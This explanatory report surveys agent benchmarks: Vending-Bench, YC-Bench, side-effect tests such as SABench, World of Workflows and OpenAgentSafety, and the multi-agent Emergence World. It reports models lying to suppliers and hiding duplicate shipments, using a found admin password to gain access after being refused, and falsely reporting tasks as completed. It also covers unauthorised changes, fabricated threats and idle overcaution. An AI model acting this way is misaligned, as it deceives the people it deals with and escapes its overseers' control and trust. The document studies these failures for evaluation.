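In the original Vending-Bench, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It can send and read email, search the web, and check its money and stock. It instructs a second agent to do the physical work of filling the machine, collecting cash and changing prices. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also wait for the next day.

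The agent finds wholesalers through the search engine and writes to them. If the wholesaler is a real company, GPT-4o writes its reply, using information from the web about what the company sells. To order, the agent must specify the products, quantities, delivery address and an account to charge. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent receives an email about the delivery.

GPT-4o also sets each product's normal price, normal daily sales and price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above normal would cut sales by about 20%. A formula then adjusts the result for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise. Backlund and Petersson kept each part of the job simple on purpose, to test whether agents could keep doing easy things for a long time.

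Because the agent sees only its recent history, it can store information in a notepad, a table of labelled entries and a database searchable by meaning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes cash, uncollected takings and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

### From a misread date to the end of trading

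Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, shows how a mistake that cost nothing at first could end a business.

A supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although deliveries could come later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine, and this produced an error because the goods weren't in storage. The agent could still have recovered by waiting for the delivery email or checking the stock again that evening.

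The agent instead treated the error as a system failure. It also wrongly assumed that the business would end after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team, and announced that the business was closing. But the simulation had no procedure for closing a business, so the daily fee continued. The agent took the charges for theft and reported them to the FBI as a cyber financial crime. When it received automatic messages to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead. By its own count, it had lost $24 in fees and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

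The company's stock record was correct throughout. The false assumption existed only in the agent's context, where each new email about the emergency seemed to confirm it. This resembles self-conditioning, but a single run can't show that reading its own messages made the model worse.

Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson examined began when a model assumed that an order had arrived before it had. In its worst run, o3-mini tried to restock too early and looked for someone to solve the problem. Later it began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank to one second, and demanded more than $30,000 for an order worth $272.50.

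A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and stopped working for hundreds of messages. The delivery email was in its inbox for most of that time. The model eventually found that the email was dated after its attempt to fill the machine, worked out what had happened, and made some sales.

### The 2025 results and the context window

Each model ran five times. One person also did the job for five hours through a chat interface, without prior knowledge of the task.

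| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at the end (day 67) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than twice as much as the person, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which isn't in the table, had one successful run and four that failed within days. An employer who saw only the best run of either model would not have known about the risk. There was only one human run, so the comparison of reliability is incomplete, although the participant thought bankruptcy very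 unlikely however often they repeated the job.

Backlund and Petersson found little sign that agents collapse because their context window fills up and old information starts to drop out. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the window filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before.

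Nine averages are too few to rule out a relationship, since a correlation of this size is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The individual cases are more convincing, because Gemini 2.0 Pro's early failures came before its window was full. Backlund and Petersson also varied the window size for GPT-4o mini, and agents with larger windows did worse. So the amount of text seems to matter less than what it contains.

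The researchers also varied the daily fee charged to the business. Raising it to $5 ended every GPT-4o mini run within 100 simulated days, but removing it didn't increase sales because the agent tended to do nothing day after day. Inactivity was a common failure in other runs too, and all the models used their tools much less after about 120 days.

### A full year with hostile suppliers

Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, has since replaced the test with *Vending-Bench 2*. The new version still gives the agent $500 and charges $2 a day, but each run lasts a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, unless the agent goes bankrupt. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or offer one thing and deliver another, and the agent must bargain even with honest ones. Deliveries may come late, trusted suppliers may go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The company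 based these changes on its experience with real vending machines. It also gave the agent better tools for notes and reminders.

The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, and the leaderboard averages five runs per model. Unsold stock no longer adds to the score, which changes what counts as good management. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most successful run on the original test, the agent kept ordering new products instead of using what it had in storage, and the stored stock counted towards its net worth.

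Scores have risen quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, averaged just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in early 2026, and Claude Opus 5 later reached $11,182. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol at $14,428. Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 an average of $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 only $5,422. Small differences between models mean little because each model was run only a few times.

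*Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that, so there is plenty of room for improvement. The estimate doesn't come from a person running the business for a year, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary shopkeeper would do.

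The difference between good and bad runs also seems to have changed. In 2025 every model eventually stopped selling. Andon Labs now reports that the leading models use their tools at a steady rate all year, and that they do well because they find good prices, either by bargaining or by changing suppliers. If so, a test designed to measure whether agents stay coherent now largely measures how well the best models buy and sell. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's result and $63,000 would then probably come more from mediocre business decisions than from a breakdown.

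Some of the money also came from dishonesty. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. It also claimed the relationship had lasted for months, when it had lasted about three weeks. In another run, it asked its supplier for a discount, was refused, and then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted price, which the competitor matched. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the correct figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers.

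Grok 4.7 went further and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. The agent reads those notes for the rest of the year, so one bad decision can cause the same misconduct repeatedly. Evaluators can't detect this kind of compounding failure from the bank balance, because each repetition makes the company richer.

### Bad clients and early choices

YC-Bench gives the agent $200,000 and a startup with a fixed staff to run for a simulated year. The agent chooses contracts from a marketplace, assigns employees to them and pays wages each month. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised payment and damages the company's reputation. YC-Bench tested 12 models, each on three versions of the year. Only five made a profit on average, and three ended with more than $1 million: Claude Opus 4.6 ($1.27 million), GLM-5 ($1.21 million) and GPT-5.4.

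In YC-Bench, the successful models pulled ahead of the others after about 60 days. Early choices matter because each completed contract increases that client's trust and slightly reduces every other client's, and high trust can halve the work that a client's later contracts require. The best agents concentrated on one or two clients from the beginning, completed more contracts per month and gained still more trust. Agents that spread their work among many clients never got much of a reduction in workload. Each completed contract also raised the wages of the staff who worked on it, so these agents' costs rose faster than their income.

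Accepting the wrong clients was even worse, and was the main cause of 47% of bankruptcies. About a third of the contracts come from clients who secretly add work after the agent accepts, so it almost always misses the deadline. These clients offer attractive payments, and the agent can identify them only from its own record of failures. The agent sees only the last 20 turns, so it has to write their names on a notepad to remember them. In two-thirds of the runs, it wrote no note about clients to avoid. Half of the models accepted contracts from these clients more often than if they had chosen at random.

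He and colleagues traced these failures by plotting the company's funds over time, calculating the share of contracts from bad clients, comparing the final level of trust with each client and reading the agents' notes. They also classified missed deadlines by cause, separating bad clients from unsuitable staff and from employees with too many assignments at once. This analysis is much more informative than a final balance. For example, an auditor could see that an agent failed in June because it had never recorded what happened in March.

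The evidence is mostly correlational. A model that chooses clients well in February will probably choose well in October too, so the early lead may be a sign of a better model rather than the cause of its later success. Use of the notepad was the strongest predictor of success, but that may also be because better models take better notes.

Other simulations make early errors harder to notice. In *MerchantBench* (2026), the agent runs one online store continuously, and demand changes in a pattern taken from real e-commerce data. A correct note about a bad client in YC-Bench stays useful all year, but a note about demand in *MerchantBench* can be correct in spring and wrong by autumn. Information about individual orders also arrives late, so the agent may repeat a poor purchase several times before it sees the first results. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) extends the startup format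 to 500 days and finds that current models still struggle to plan over that period while conditions change.

### What a final balance can identify

An agent's final balance doesn't show whether it lost money through poor strategy or through an error that persisted. Suppose one agent earns $30 a day for 360 days, for a total of $10,800. Another pays its suppliers too much, earns only $24 a day and finishes with $8,640. A third trades as well as the first for 288 days, then misreads a delivery date and never sells anything again, so it also finishes with $8,640.

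A daily record would distinguish these two agents, because one's balance grows slowly all year and the other's suddenly stops growing. Other cases are harder. If an agent loses its best supplier through an error in the second month, it may then earn $24 a day for the rest of the year, exactly like an agent that never looked for a good supplier. In YC-Bench, slightly worse choices also cause a growing gap even without an identifiable mistake, because trust compounds.

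An agent's strategy can have a large effect on its results. *OpenLoopEvolve* (2026) describes a method for improving the written policy that guides an agent's decisions. On YC-Bench, agents with an improved policy earned more, completed more contracts and survived more often than agents that kept the initial policy all year. Some of this gain may come from catching errors earlier, but a low balance can also reflect a poor strategy, so it isn't enough to show that errors compounded.

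*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and a year on a simulated Chinese marketplace. Besides money, it measures negotiation, fraud avoidance, solvency, efficiency, execution and learning, each with a separate score. If an agent negotiates well all year but its solvency deteriorates after one fraudulent purchase, the scores can help an investigator decide where to look, but they don't establish that the purchase caused the decline.

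Restarting a run from a saved state could distinguish compounding errors from general weakness at business. In the case of the misread delivery date, an evaluator would save the full state that morning, including the money, stock, pending orders, notes and recent messages. Several runs would continue from that state unchanged, and several others would continue without the agent's mistaken assumption that the goods had arrived. If the error did no lasting damage, the average gap between the two groups' final balances should equal its immediate cost. A larger gap would be evidence of compounding. The misread date had almost no immediate cost, so nearly any gap would count. General weakness at business could not explain the gap by itself, since both groups use the same model.

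The same method could also show where the error persists. After an agent in YC-Bench loses money to a bad client, the evaluator could restore the company's money and reputation but leave the failure in the agent's context, or remove the failure from the context but leave the losses in place. If only the financial repair helps, the damage lies in the company's state. If clearing the context helps, the model is reacting badly to its own history, as in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. The evaluator could also let a strong model take over a weak model's company on day 60. If the company recovers, the weak model's early choices had not yet ruined it, and most of the weak model's later losses must come from its decisions after day 60.

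Models don't give the same answer every time, and Vending-Bench adds random demand and suppliers simulated by another model, so each comparison needs many continuations. YC-Bench is better suited to these comparisons because its rules are deterministic, which leaves the agent as the main source of chance. Andon Labs paid $810 in fees for a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so twenty continuations from the middle of the year would cost roughly $8,000 with Astra and $1,000 with Sol.

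Editing an agent's history can also create inconsistencies. When Sinha and colleagues changed the answers of models that had written out their reasoning, the new answers no longer matched that reasoning, and the mismatch might have affected the models too. An evaluator who deletes a mistaken email also has to remove every later reference to it.

The choice of error matters just as much. If the evaluator works backwards from a collapsed business to its first mistake, the test will cover only mistakes that preceded a collapse. It would miss cases like Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also misread a delivery but later resumed trading. A fair test would set the rule for choosing the error beforehand, for example by restarting every run at its first failed attempt to fill the machine, whether or not the business later recovered.

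## Detecting changes that nobody asked for

In one task from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the agent had to answer a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the 11 models also added a comment to an internal support ticket about the same fault. The comment was probably harmless, but a test that checked only for the reply would miss it, and would also miss an agent closing the ticket while the fault remained.

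The task belongs to SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorised change. This overstates how often agents complete a task and also make unauthorised changes, because the scorer counts the goal as met whatever the agent does in 45 of the tasks. In these tasks the request is ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the description, and the agent should ask before acting. They account for 192 of the 252 runs behind the 12.8%. On the other tasks the rate was 4.1%, or 60 of 1,477 successful runs. Success rates were also a poor guide to which model was safer. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal about 88% of the time, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

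### Comparing the state before and after

To find side effects of any kind, an evaluator records the state of the environment before the agent starts and after it finishes, then lists every difference. The side effects are the differences that remain after the evaluator removes those the task permits and those that would have happened without the agent.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies most of this procedure to replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It stores each service as a set of database tables and sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified rows. Each of its 224 tasks lists the expected changes and the fields to ignore, such as the time of the last edit. An agent fails the task if it makes any other change, so the test writers don't have to predict what damage it might do.

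Only the agent changes Pysklo and colleagues' replicas, so they don't need to subtract changes that would have happened anyway. In most organisations, other people and processes change things too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues studied this problem in gridworlds in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They separated the baseline, the state used for comparison, from the measure of how far the agent has moved the world away from it. The starting state is the simplest baseline, but using it attributes changes to the agent that would have happened anyway. If developers also train an agent to minimise differences from the starting state, the agent gains a reason to stop other people from changing things.

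For testing, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) recommends comparing the outcome with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. This requires a second simulation, and one comparison isn't enough in a chaotic environment, where a tiny difference can alter everything that follows. *SafeLife 1.0* therefore compares samples of 1,000 states from a run with the agent and a run without it. A simulated office with language models as colleagues would need several runs without the agent for much the same reason.

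Suppose laptop L7 comes back from repair, and an employee tells an agent to close ticket 41, which links to the laptop's record. The agent has to give a reason and selects "replaced" instead of "repaired". An automatic rule marks the linked laptop as retired whenever someone closes a ticket with the reason "replaced". Every night, another rule raises the priority of tickets that have been open for a week.

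| Record | Before | After, with the agent | After, without the agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 41, status | open | closed | open | permitted |
| Ticket 41, reason | none | replaced | none | permitted |
| Laptop L7, status | in repair | retired | in repair | side effect |
| Ticket 52, priority | normal | high | high | would have happened anyway |

The agent never opened the laptop's record, and the system reported only that the ticket had closed. A log of the agent's actions would show one permitted edit to a ticket. The damage appears only when the evaluator compares the records. Without the second run, the evaluator would also blame the agent for the change to ticket 52.

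The evaluator should also look for changes that occur only in the run without the agent. For example, if the agent closes the wrong ticket, an overdue reminder might never go out. Comparing the start and end of the agent's own run would not reveal the missing reminder.

### Hidden rules in World of Workflows

*World of Workflows* tests agents in a system with thousands of such rules. The system is the free developer version of ServiceNow, filled with mock data. Companies use ServiceNow to manage IT support, equipment and staff requests. A business rule changes the database immediately when a condition is met, while a workflow can carry out a multi-step process.

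One workflow can set off another. In the paper's main example, an agent assigns a user a piece of equipment, bringing the user's total to more than three. A workflow then lowers the user's clearance level, which triggers a second workflow that takes away any equipment requiring a higher level than the user now has. The agent sees only that its assignment succeeded, so it may break company policy by giving the user another item based on the old clearance. A single update in the paper's examples produced 88 recorded changes in four tables.

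The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, the agent must complete a job of about 13 actions without breaking its constraints. In another 50, a model reads a finished sequence of actions and must identify which constraint the actions broke and where. In the remaining 134, a model must predict the changes that a sequence of actions will cause, or work out the actions from the changes.

Experts wrote ten constraints. For example, nobody may have more than three active incidents assigned to them, and equipment worth over $10,000 can't go to a user who already has more than two active items. The scorer uses the database to check whether the agent reached its goal and whether it broke a constraint along the way. This check is narrower than the full comparison of records because it doesn't penalize an unwanted change that breaks none of the constraints.

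*World of Workflows* ran the 50 jobs in two versions. In the ordinary version, the agent saw only the replies from its tools. In the other, it also saw a log of the resulting database changes, with the old and new values.

| Model | Completed, tool replies only | Completed without a violation, tool replies only | Completed, changes shown | Completed without a violation, changes shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
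| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

When the four models saw only the tool replies, they completed 59 of 200 jobs in total and broke a constraint in 49 of those. When they could see a log of the changes, they completed 84 and broke a constraint in 47. The log therefore raised the number of safe completions from 10 to 37 but hardly reduced the number of unsafe ones. Models often lost track of records as the changes accumulated, and they generally didn't try to undo a violation. No model recognised any of the jobs that were impossible to complete within the constraints, although the prompt included an instruction to report them.

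When models reviewed finished sequences of an agent's work, they identified the violation about 4% to 6% of the time from the actions and tool replies alone, and 24% to 42% of the time when they also had the log of changes. They also had difficulty predicting the changes in advance, and their predictions overlapped with the real changes by only about 20% on average. Real companies may not be able to supply the log, because detailed auditing costs money, slows the system down and often requires special access.

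These violation rates don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary offices. Experts designed the jobs around violations, and agents had to follow the steps in the given order even if a shorter route would have avoided the problem. The workflows also cover only part of one company's software.

Newer models do better, but they still break constraints often. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo et al., 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 20 of the 50 jobs. With a simple scaffold, each model completed 40% to 55% of the 20 jobs, and completed 20% to 35% of the 20 without breaking a constraint. Together, the models broke a constraint in 17 of the 40 jobs they completed.

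Gao and colleagues then gave the models a scaffold that learns the hidden rules. After a practice job, it looks for outcomes the agent didn't expect, proposes a rule that could have caused them, and tests that rule in a fresh copy of the system. It also checks each proposed action against company policy. Safe completion rose to between 65% and 80%. When the researchers deleted the learned rules from one model's scaffold but kept everything else, its rate fell from 75% to 40%, so lacking the rules had caused many of the failures. However, the test jobs were new versions of the same ten types used for practice, so the agents had already had a chance to discover the relevant rules. That may not be true when a firm gives its agent a new kind of work.

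### OpenAgentSafety's list of harms

In *OpenAgentSafety* (July 2025), Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues tried to measure unsafe actions in a simulated workplace. They reused GitLab, ownCloud and Plane from TheAgentCompany and added simulated colleagues and customers, some of whom try to manipulate the agent. The 356 tasks cover eight kinds of harm, including data loss, privacy breaches and financial loss.

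For each task, a script checks for particular unsafe outcomes, such as the deletion of a protected file. These scripts could easily miss an unusual kind of damage because they check only for listed outcomes, whereas Pysklo and colleagues prohibit any change they have not explicitly allowed. A language model, GPT-4.1, also reads the agent's reasoning and actions to find harmful attempts that failed.

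According to this judge, agents acted unsafely in 49% of the relevant runs with Claude Sonnet 4, 53% with GPT-5 and 73% with o3-mini. The scripts detected unsafe outcomes in 32% to 52%. Both sets of figures leave out runs in which the agent never got far enough to do harm, often because it had trouble with a website or a login. These made up 35% to 49% of runs, so a more capable agent might cause more harm by getting further.

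Malicious requests explain only some of these results. In one task with an innocent user, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a company's code. In another, several models made a private code repository public because a fired employee asked them to.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are the newest models in this comparison. Results from similar tests of newer models are too varied to show a trend. *SABER* (2026), which tests coding agents in project workspaces, reports harmful actions in 54.7% of runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9% for GPT-5.4. *AURA-Eval* (2026) reports an unsafe rate of 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

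The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. In *AURA-Eval*, frontier models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user wanted, but in 27% to 40% when there wasn't. A benchmark's overall rate therefore depends partly on what share of its requests can't be fulfilled safely.

### Where detection breaks down

The evaluator has to decide which changes a task permits, and people often disagree about this. Three people who hadn't worked on SABench judged whether its tasks permitted 106 possible changes. On 28 of the changes, there was no majority for either yes or no. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark in 72 cases and would have allowed a change that the benchmark prohibited in the other six. The results also depend heavily on the policy chosen. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all SABench runs under the standard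 policy, but in 7.6% if the evaluator counted only changes that people outside the company could see.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran into the same problem in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, where they gave small language models access to simulated company databases and measured how much protected data was permanently lost. One task was to delete everything the application didn't use, and the list of things to keep left out a backup copy of the orders. An agent that deleted the backup was following its instructions, but many administrators would call this damage. On MySQL, a common database system, agents caused permanent losses in 15% of trials with standard settings if deleting the backup counts as damage, and in 7% if it doesn't.

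A change can also happen after the evaluator has recorded the final state. Casheekar and Tangirala showed this with delays of a quarter of a second, and Li (2026) studied longer delays in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. In Li's simulation, an agent sends a request, such as an email or a post, and gets no answer because the service is still working on it. If the agent checks, finds nothing and sends the request again, both go through. Frontier models created duplicates in 56% of such cases, although their instructions were to perform every action exactly once.

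Li proves that checking can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on the delay. Until a slow request takes effect, it looks exactly like a lost one. An agent that always resends lost requests will therefore also resend some slow ones. The evaluator faces the same uncertainty, because a check made too early will find one email while the second is still pending. Li's simulation completes all pending requests before it scores the run, which is possible because the simulation controls them.

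Scheduled changes are harder to catch. An agent that needs to free disk space might set old records to expire in 30 days. A before-and-after comparison that day would show one altered setting and no missing records. The evaluator would have to move the simulated clock past the expiry date to find the damage.

Some harm leaves the records unchanged. An agent might read a salary file it has no reason to open, or tell a customer something confidential. It might also make a document public for an hour and then restore the original setting, so the states before and after match. In the database study, Kaya and colleagues hid an administrator's password in a table, where agents could read it without changing the data. In 24 of 4,032 trials, agents read the password and used it to gain extra access, mostly after the system had refused them permission.

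Evaluators therefore need a record of what the agent read and sent, as well as the two states. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their replicas because the agent can't see them and they don't affect the score. This is reasonable for a capability test, but an employer would want to know if an agent had notified 500 people by mistake.

Language models can search long records for this kind of harm, but they make serious errors. Vijayvargiya and colleagues asked two experts to review 100 of GPT-4o's runs. The experts classified 72% as unsafe, while GPT-4.1 classified only 36% that way. GPT-4.1 often missed harm when the agent acted without first saying it would comply, and it tended to treat a tool error as the end of a run that had continued. The published rates of 49% to 73% are therefore probably too low. A second judge, trained specifically for safety, overcounted instead,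 labelling 82% of the runs unsafe.

The agents' own reports are even less useful. Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had created a duplicate.

### Graders that reward doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. It found that seven had flaws in how they judged success and seven had flaws in their tasks, such as shortcuts that let an agent pass without the skill being tested.

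τ-bench (tau-bench) is a customer-service simulation that compares the final database with the expected one. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket. For these requests, the correct final database is the same as the original, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that only returned empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o.

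This weakness is worse in a test for side effects, because an agent that does nothing never causes any. Evaluators should therefore report side effects together with completed work, and an agent should have to explain why it is refusing an impossible request. In SABench, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes but also had the highest rate of unnecessary questions, at 17.3% of the tasks with clear instructions, so some of its apparent safety may have come from doing less.

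Faulty tasks can also make good agents look worse. The best accuracy on a cleaned version of the airline tasks is 83.1%, according to Princeton University's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The best accuracy on the original tasks is 58.8%, according to its *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*. The gap suggests that problems in the original tasks greatly lowered capable agents' scores.

Kaya and colleagues found that their measure of attempted damage missed some kinds of update and counted changes that the tasks had requested. Attempted damage originally appeared to vary about four times as much between database systems as between models. After they corrected most of the scoring errors, the ratio fell to between 2.5 and 2.9.

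An evaluator can catch many such faults before testing any agent by running a few scripts with known behaviour. One script does nothing, another completes the task correctly, and others complete it but also damage an unrelated record. A sound grader gives the idle script no credit for completing the task, passes the correct one and reports all the damage. Kaya and colleagues wrote scripts for 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting too many rows or confusing test data with live data, and an evaluator could start with those.

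### How far a copy of the real system helps

In the laptop example, the wrong reason for closing the ticket did damage only because a rule connected it to the laptop's record. Without that rule in the sandbox, the same mistake would look harmless. A sandbox can reveal only the side effects its builders made possible, so an agent that causes none in a generic office may still cause many in a firm with complicated rules.

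*LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests for actions that look safe until one considers what happened earlier. The paper acknowledges that its cases are difficult partly because the researchers designed them to have this property. Finding many failures in such a test doesn't show that they are common elsewhere.

A firm can reduce both problems by copying its own rules, permissions and links between records into the sandbox. The copy will include old rules that current staff have forgotten, as well as small settings that can greatly affect the damage. Kaya and colleagues tested a database system called Valkey with live data in the section where every connection starts. In 23 of the 57 trials with permanent losses, the agent erased this section with a command intended for test data. A different layout would have prevented those losses.

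Other settings determine whether a firm can recover lost data. Cassandra, another database system, automatically saves a copy before certain deletions, and agents caused no permanent losses in 432 Cassandra trials with standard settings. On MySQL, a log of past changes can help restore data, but the researchers had turned it off while loading the original records. A real company with a complete log might have recovered more. A test with generic settings can therefore make an agent look more or less dangerous than it would be in a particular firm.

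Even a careful copy has gaps. The firm must disconnect it from payment providers, suppliers and customers, or the agent's mistakes will reach them. Simulated replacements for these outside systems respond only as programmed. The copy also becomes outdated when the firm adds a rule or changes a permission. Privacy law or company policy may require invented records in place of real ones, and then some rules may never run. For example, a rule about equipment worth more than $10,000 has no effect if nothing in the invented inventory costs that much.

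## Several agents in one lasting environment

When several agents share a database or an inbox, one agent's mistake becomes part of the information the others use, and they usually can't see how that agent arrived at it.

### A failed order, message by message

Suppose a furniture firm has four agents that share an order record. On Monday a customer asks for 60 desk lamps by Friday, and the sales agent asks the stock agent whether this is possible. The stock agent finds that the supplier's last delivery took four days and replies that Friday should work if somebody orders the lamps today. The sales agent enters "delivery Friday" in the record.

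That afternoon the purchasing agent opens the record, sees a delivery date and assumes that a colleague has already placed the order. The invoicing agent bills the customer. When the customer asks about the order on Thursday, the stock agent finds the Friday date and answers that everything is on schedule, although nobody has ordered the lamps.

The stock agent's first reply was accurate, but the sales agent dropped the condition when it shortened the reply to two words. The purchasing agent then didn't order the lamps because the record suggested that someone else already had. By Thursday the stock agent was reading its own estimate in the record and treating it as confirmation. If the sales and purchasing agents had instead both assumed that ordering was their job, both would have ordered and 120 lamps would have arrived.

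A test of the purchasing agent alone would probably give it an order without a delivery date, and the agent would buy the lamps. To find the fault, an evaluator has to run all four agents on the same record and compare that record with what the supplier received. The evaluator should also log where each claim came from, so that three repetitions of one estimate aren't counted as three sources.

Agents can also fail together when none of them has made a factual mistake. An agent may imitate another's misconduct, several may collude at a customer's expense, or one may exploit a predictable weakness in another. These failures are more likely when the agents have separate interests, so researchers have looked for them in simulated towns and markets.

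### How Emergence World works

Emergence World is a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of it for 15 days each. Each copy had ten agents, whose names, roles, rules and starting resources were the same in every copy. Four copies each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed them, with three agents each on Grok and Gemini and two each on Claude and GPT-5-mini.

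The agents have more than 120 tools. About 30 are always available, including those for moving, sending messages and planning. Roughly 40 more appear when the agent's recent reasoning suggests a need for them, and up to 50 depend on circumstances. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall and file a complaint only at the police station. The software enforces these limits regardless of what an agent says.

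Each agent has three memory systems that carry information from day to day. The first automatically records events and conversations, which the agent can search. The second is a diary in which it summarises its experience. The third stores its relationships, such as whom it trusts and whom it sees as a rival. The agents also receive real weather and news and can search the internet.

An agent must keep its energy above zero to stay alive, and recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve grants. Agents can also give credits away or steal them.

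A proposal at the town hall passes with 70% approval, and an administrative agent then carries it out. A proposal can add an article to the constitution, register a new tool, or create or permanently remove a resident. A bad decision can therefore still affect the town ten days later.

### What happened in the five worlds

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Articles added to the constitution |
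|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | few, mostly in favour | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | none | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | the most of any world, about 55% in favour | 15 |

The paper defines crimes as completed punches, thefts and acts of arson. It plots them as curves, while the totals in the table come from Akkil and colleagues' announcement of the project. The two sources don't fully agree. The paper's breakdown by agent lists only 237 violations in the mixed world, even though it includes at least one threat, which isn't a crime under the definition.

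The Grok world lasted about four days. On the first day the intelligence specialist, Blackbox, punched the conflict mediator, Anchor, who immediately hit back. About an hour later a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor responded with threats. By the end of the day five agents had broken the rules. The retaliation is a clear example of an interaction failure, because each act of it required an earlier act by another agent.

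The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely peaceful, but they didn't do what was necessary to survive, and all of them died within seven days. They never voted on the proposals they had. This world would have scored nearly as well as Claude's on a safety test that counted only crimes.

Akkil and colleagues describe Claude's 98% approval rate as rubber-stamping, but the voting rule may account for part of it. The proposer counts as a vote in favour, so a proposal passes automatically once six other agents support it. The 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 recorded votes, as expected if voting usually stopped at the sixth yes, so agents who would have objected later may not have had the chance to vote.

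The Claude world also had the most confirmed lies. A language model searched all 70,489 logged actions for deception, and the researchers checked its findings against the records of credits, votes and events. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world in which an agent with credits left told others it had none and would shut down unless they sent it one. There were far fewer separate incidents, because one lie sent to five agents counted five times.

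This check was necessary because the model that searched the logs often flagged true statements as lies. The researchers confirmed 12 of the 28 statements it flagged in the mixed world, and some of the others were accurate complaints about real thefts. The model also flagged offers to buy votes as deception. Such offers were common, with about 25 in the Grok world alone, but the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades in all five worlds. An evaluator who counted offers would have greatly overestimated corruption.

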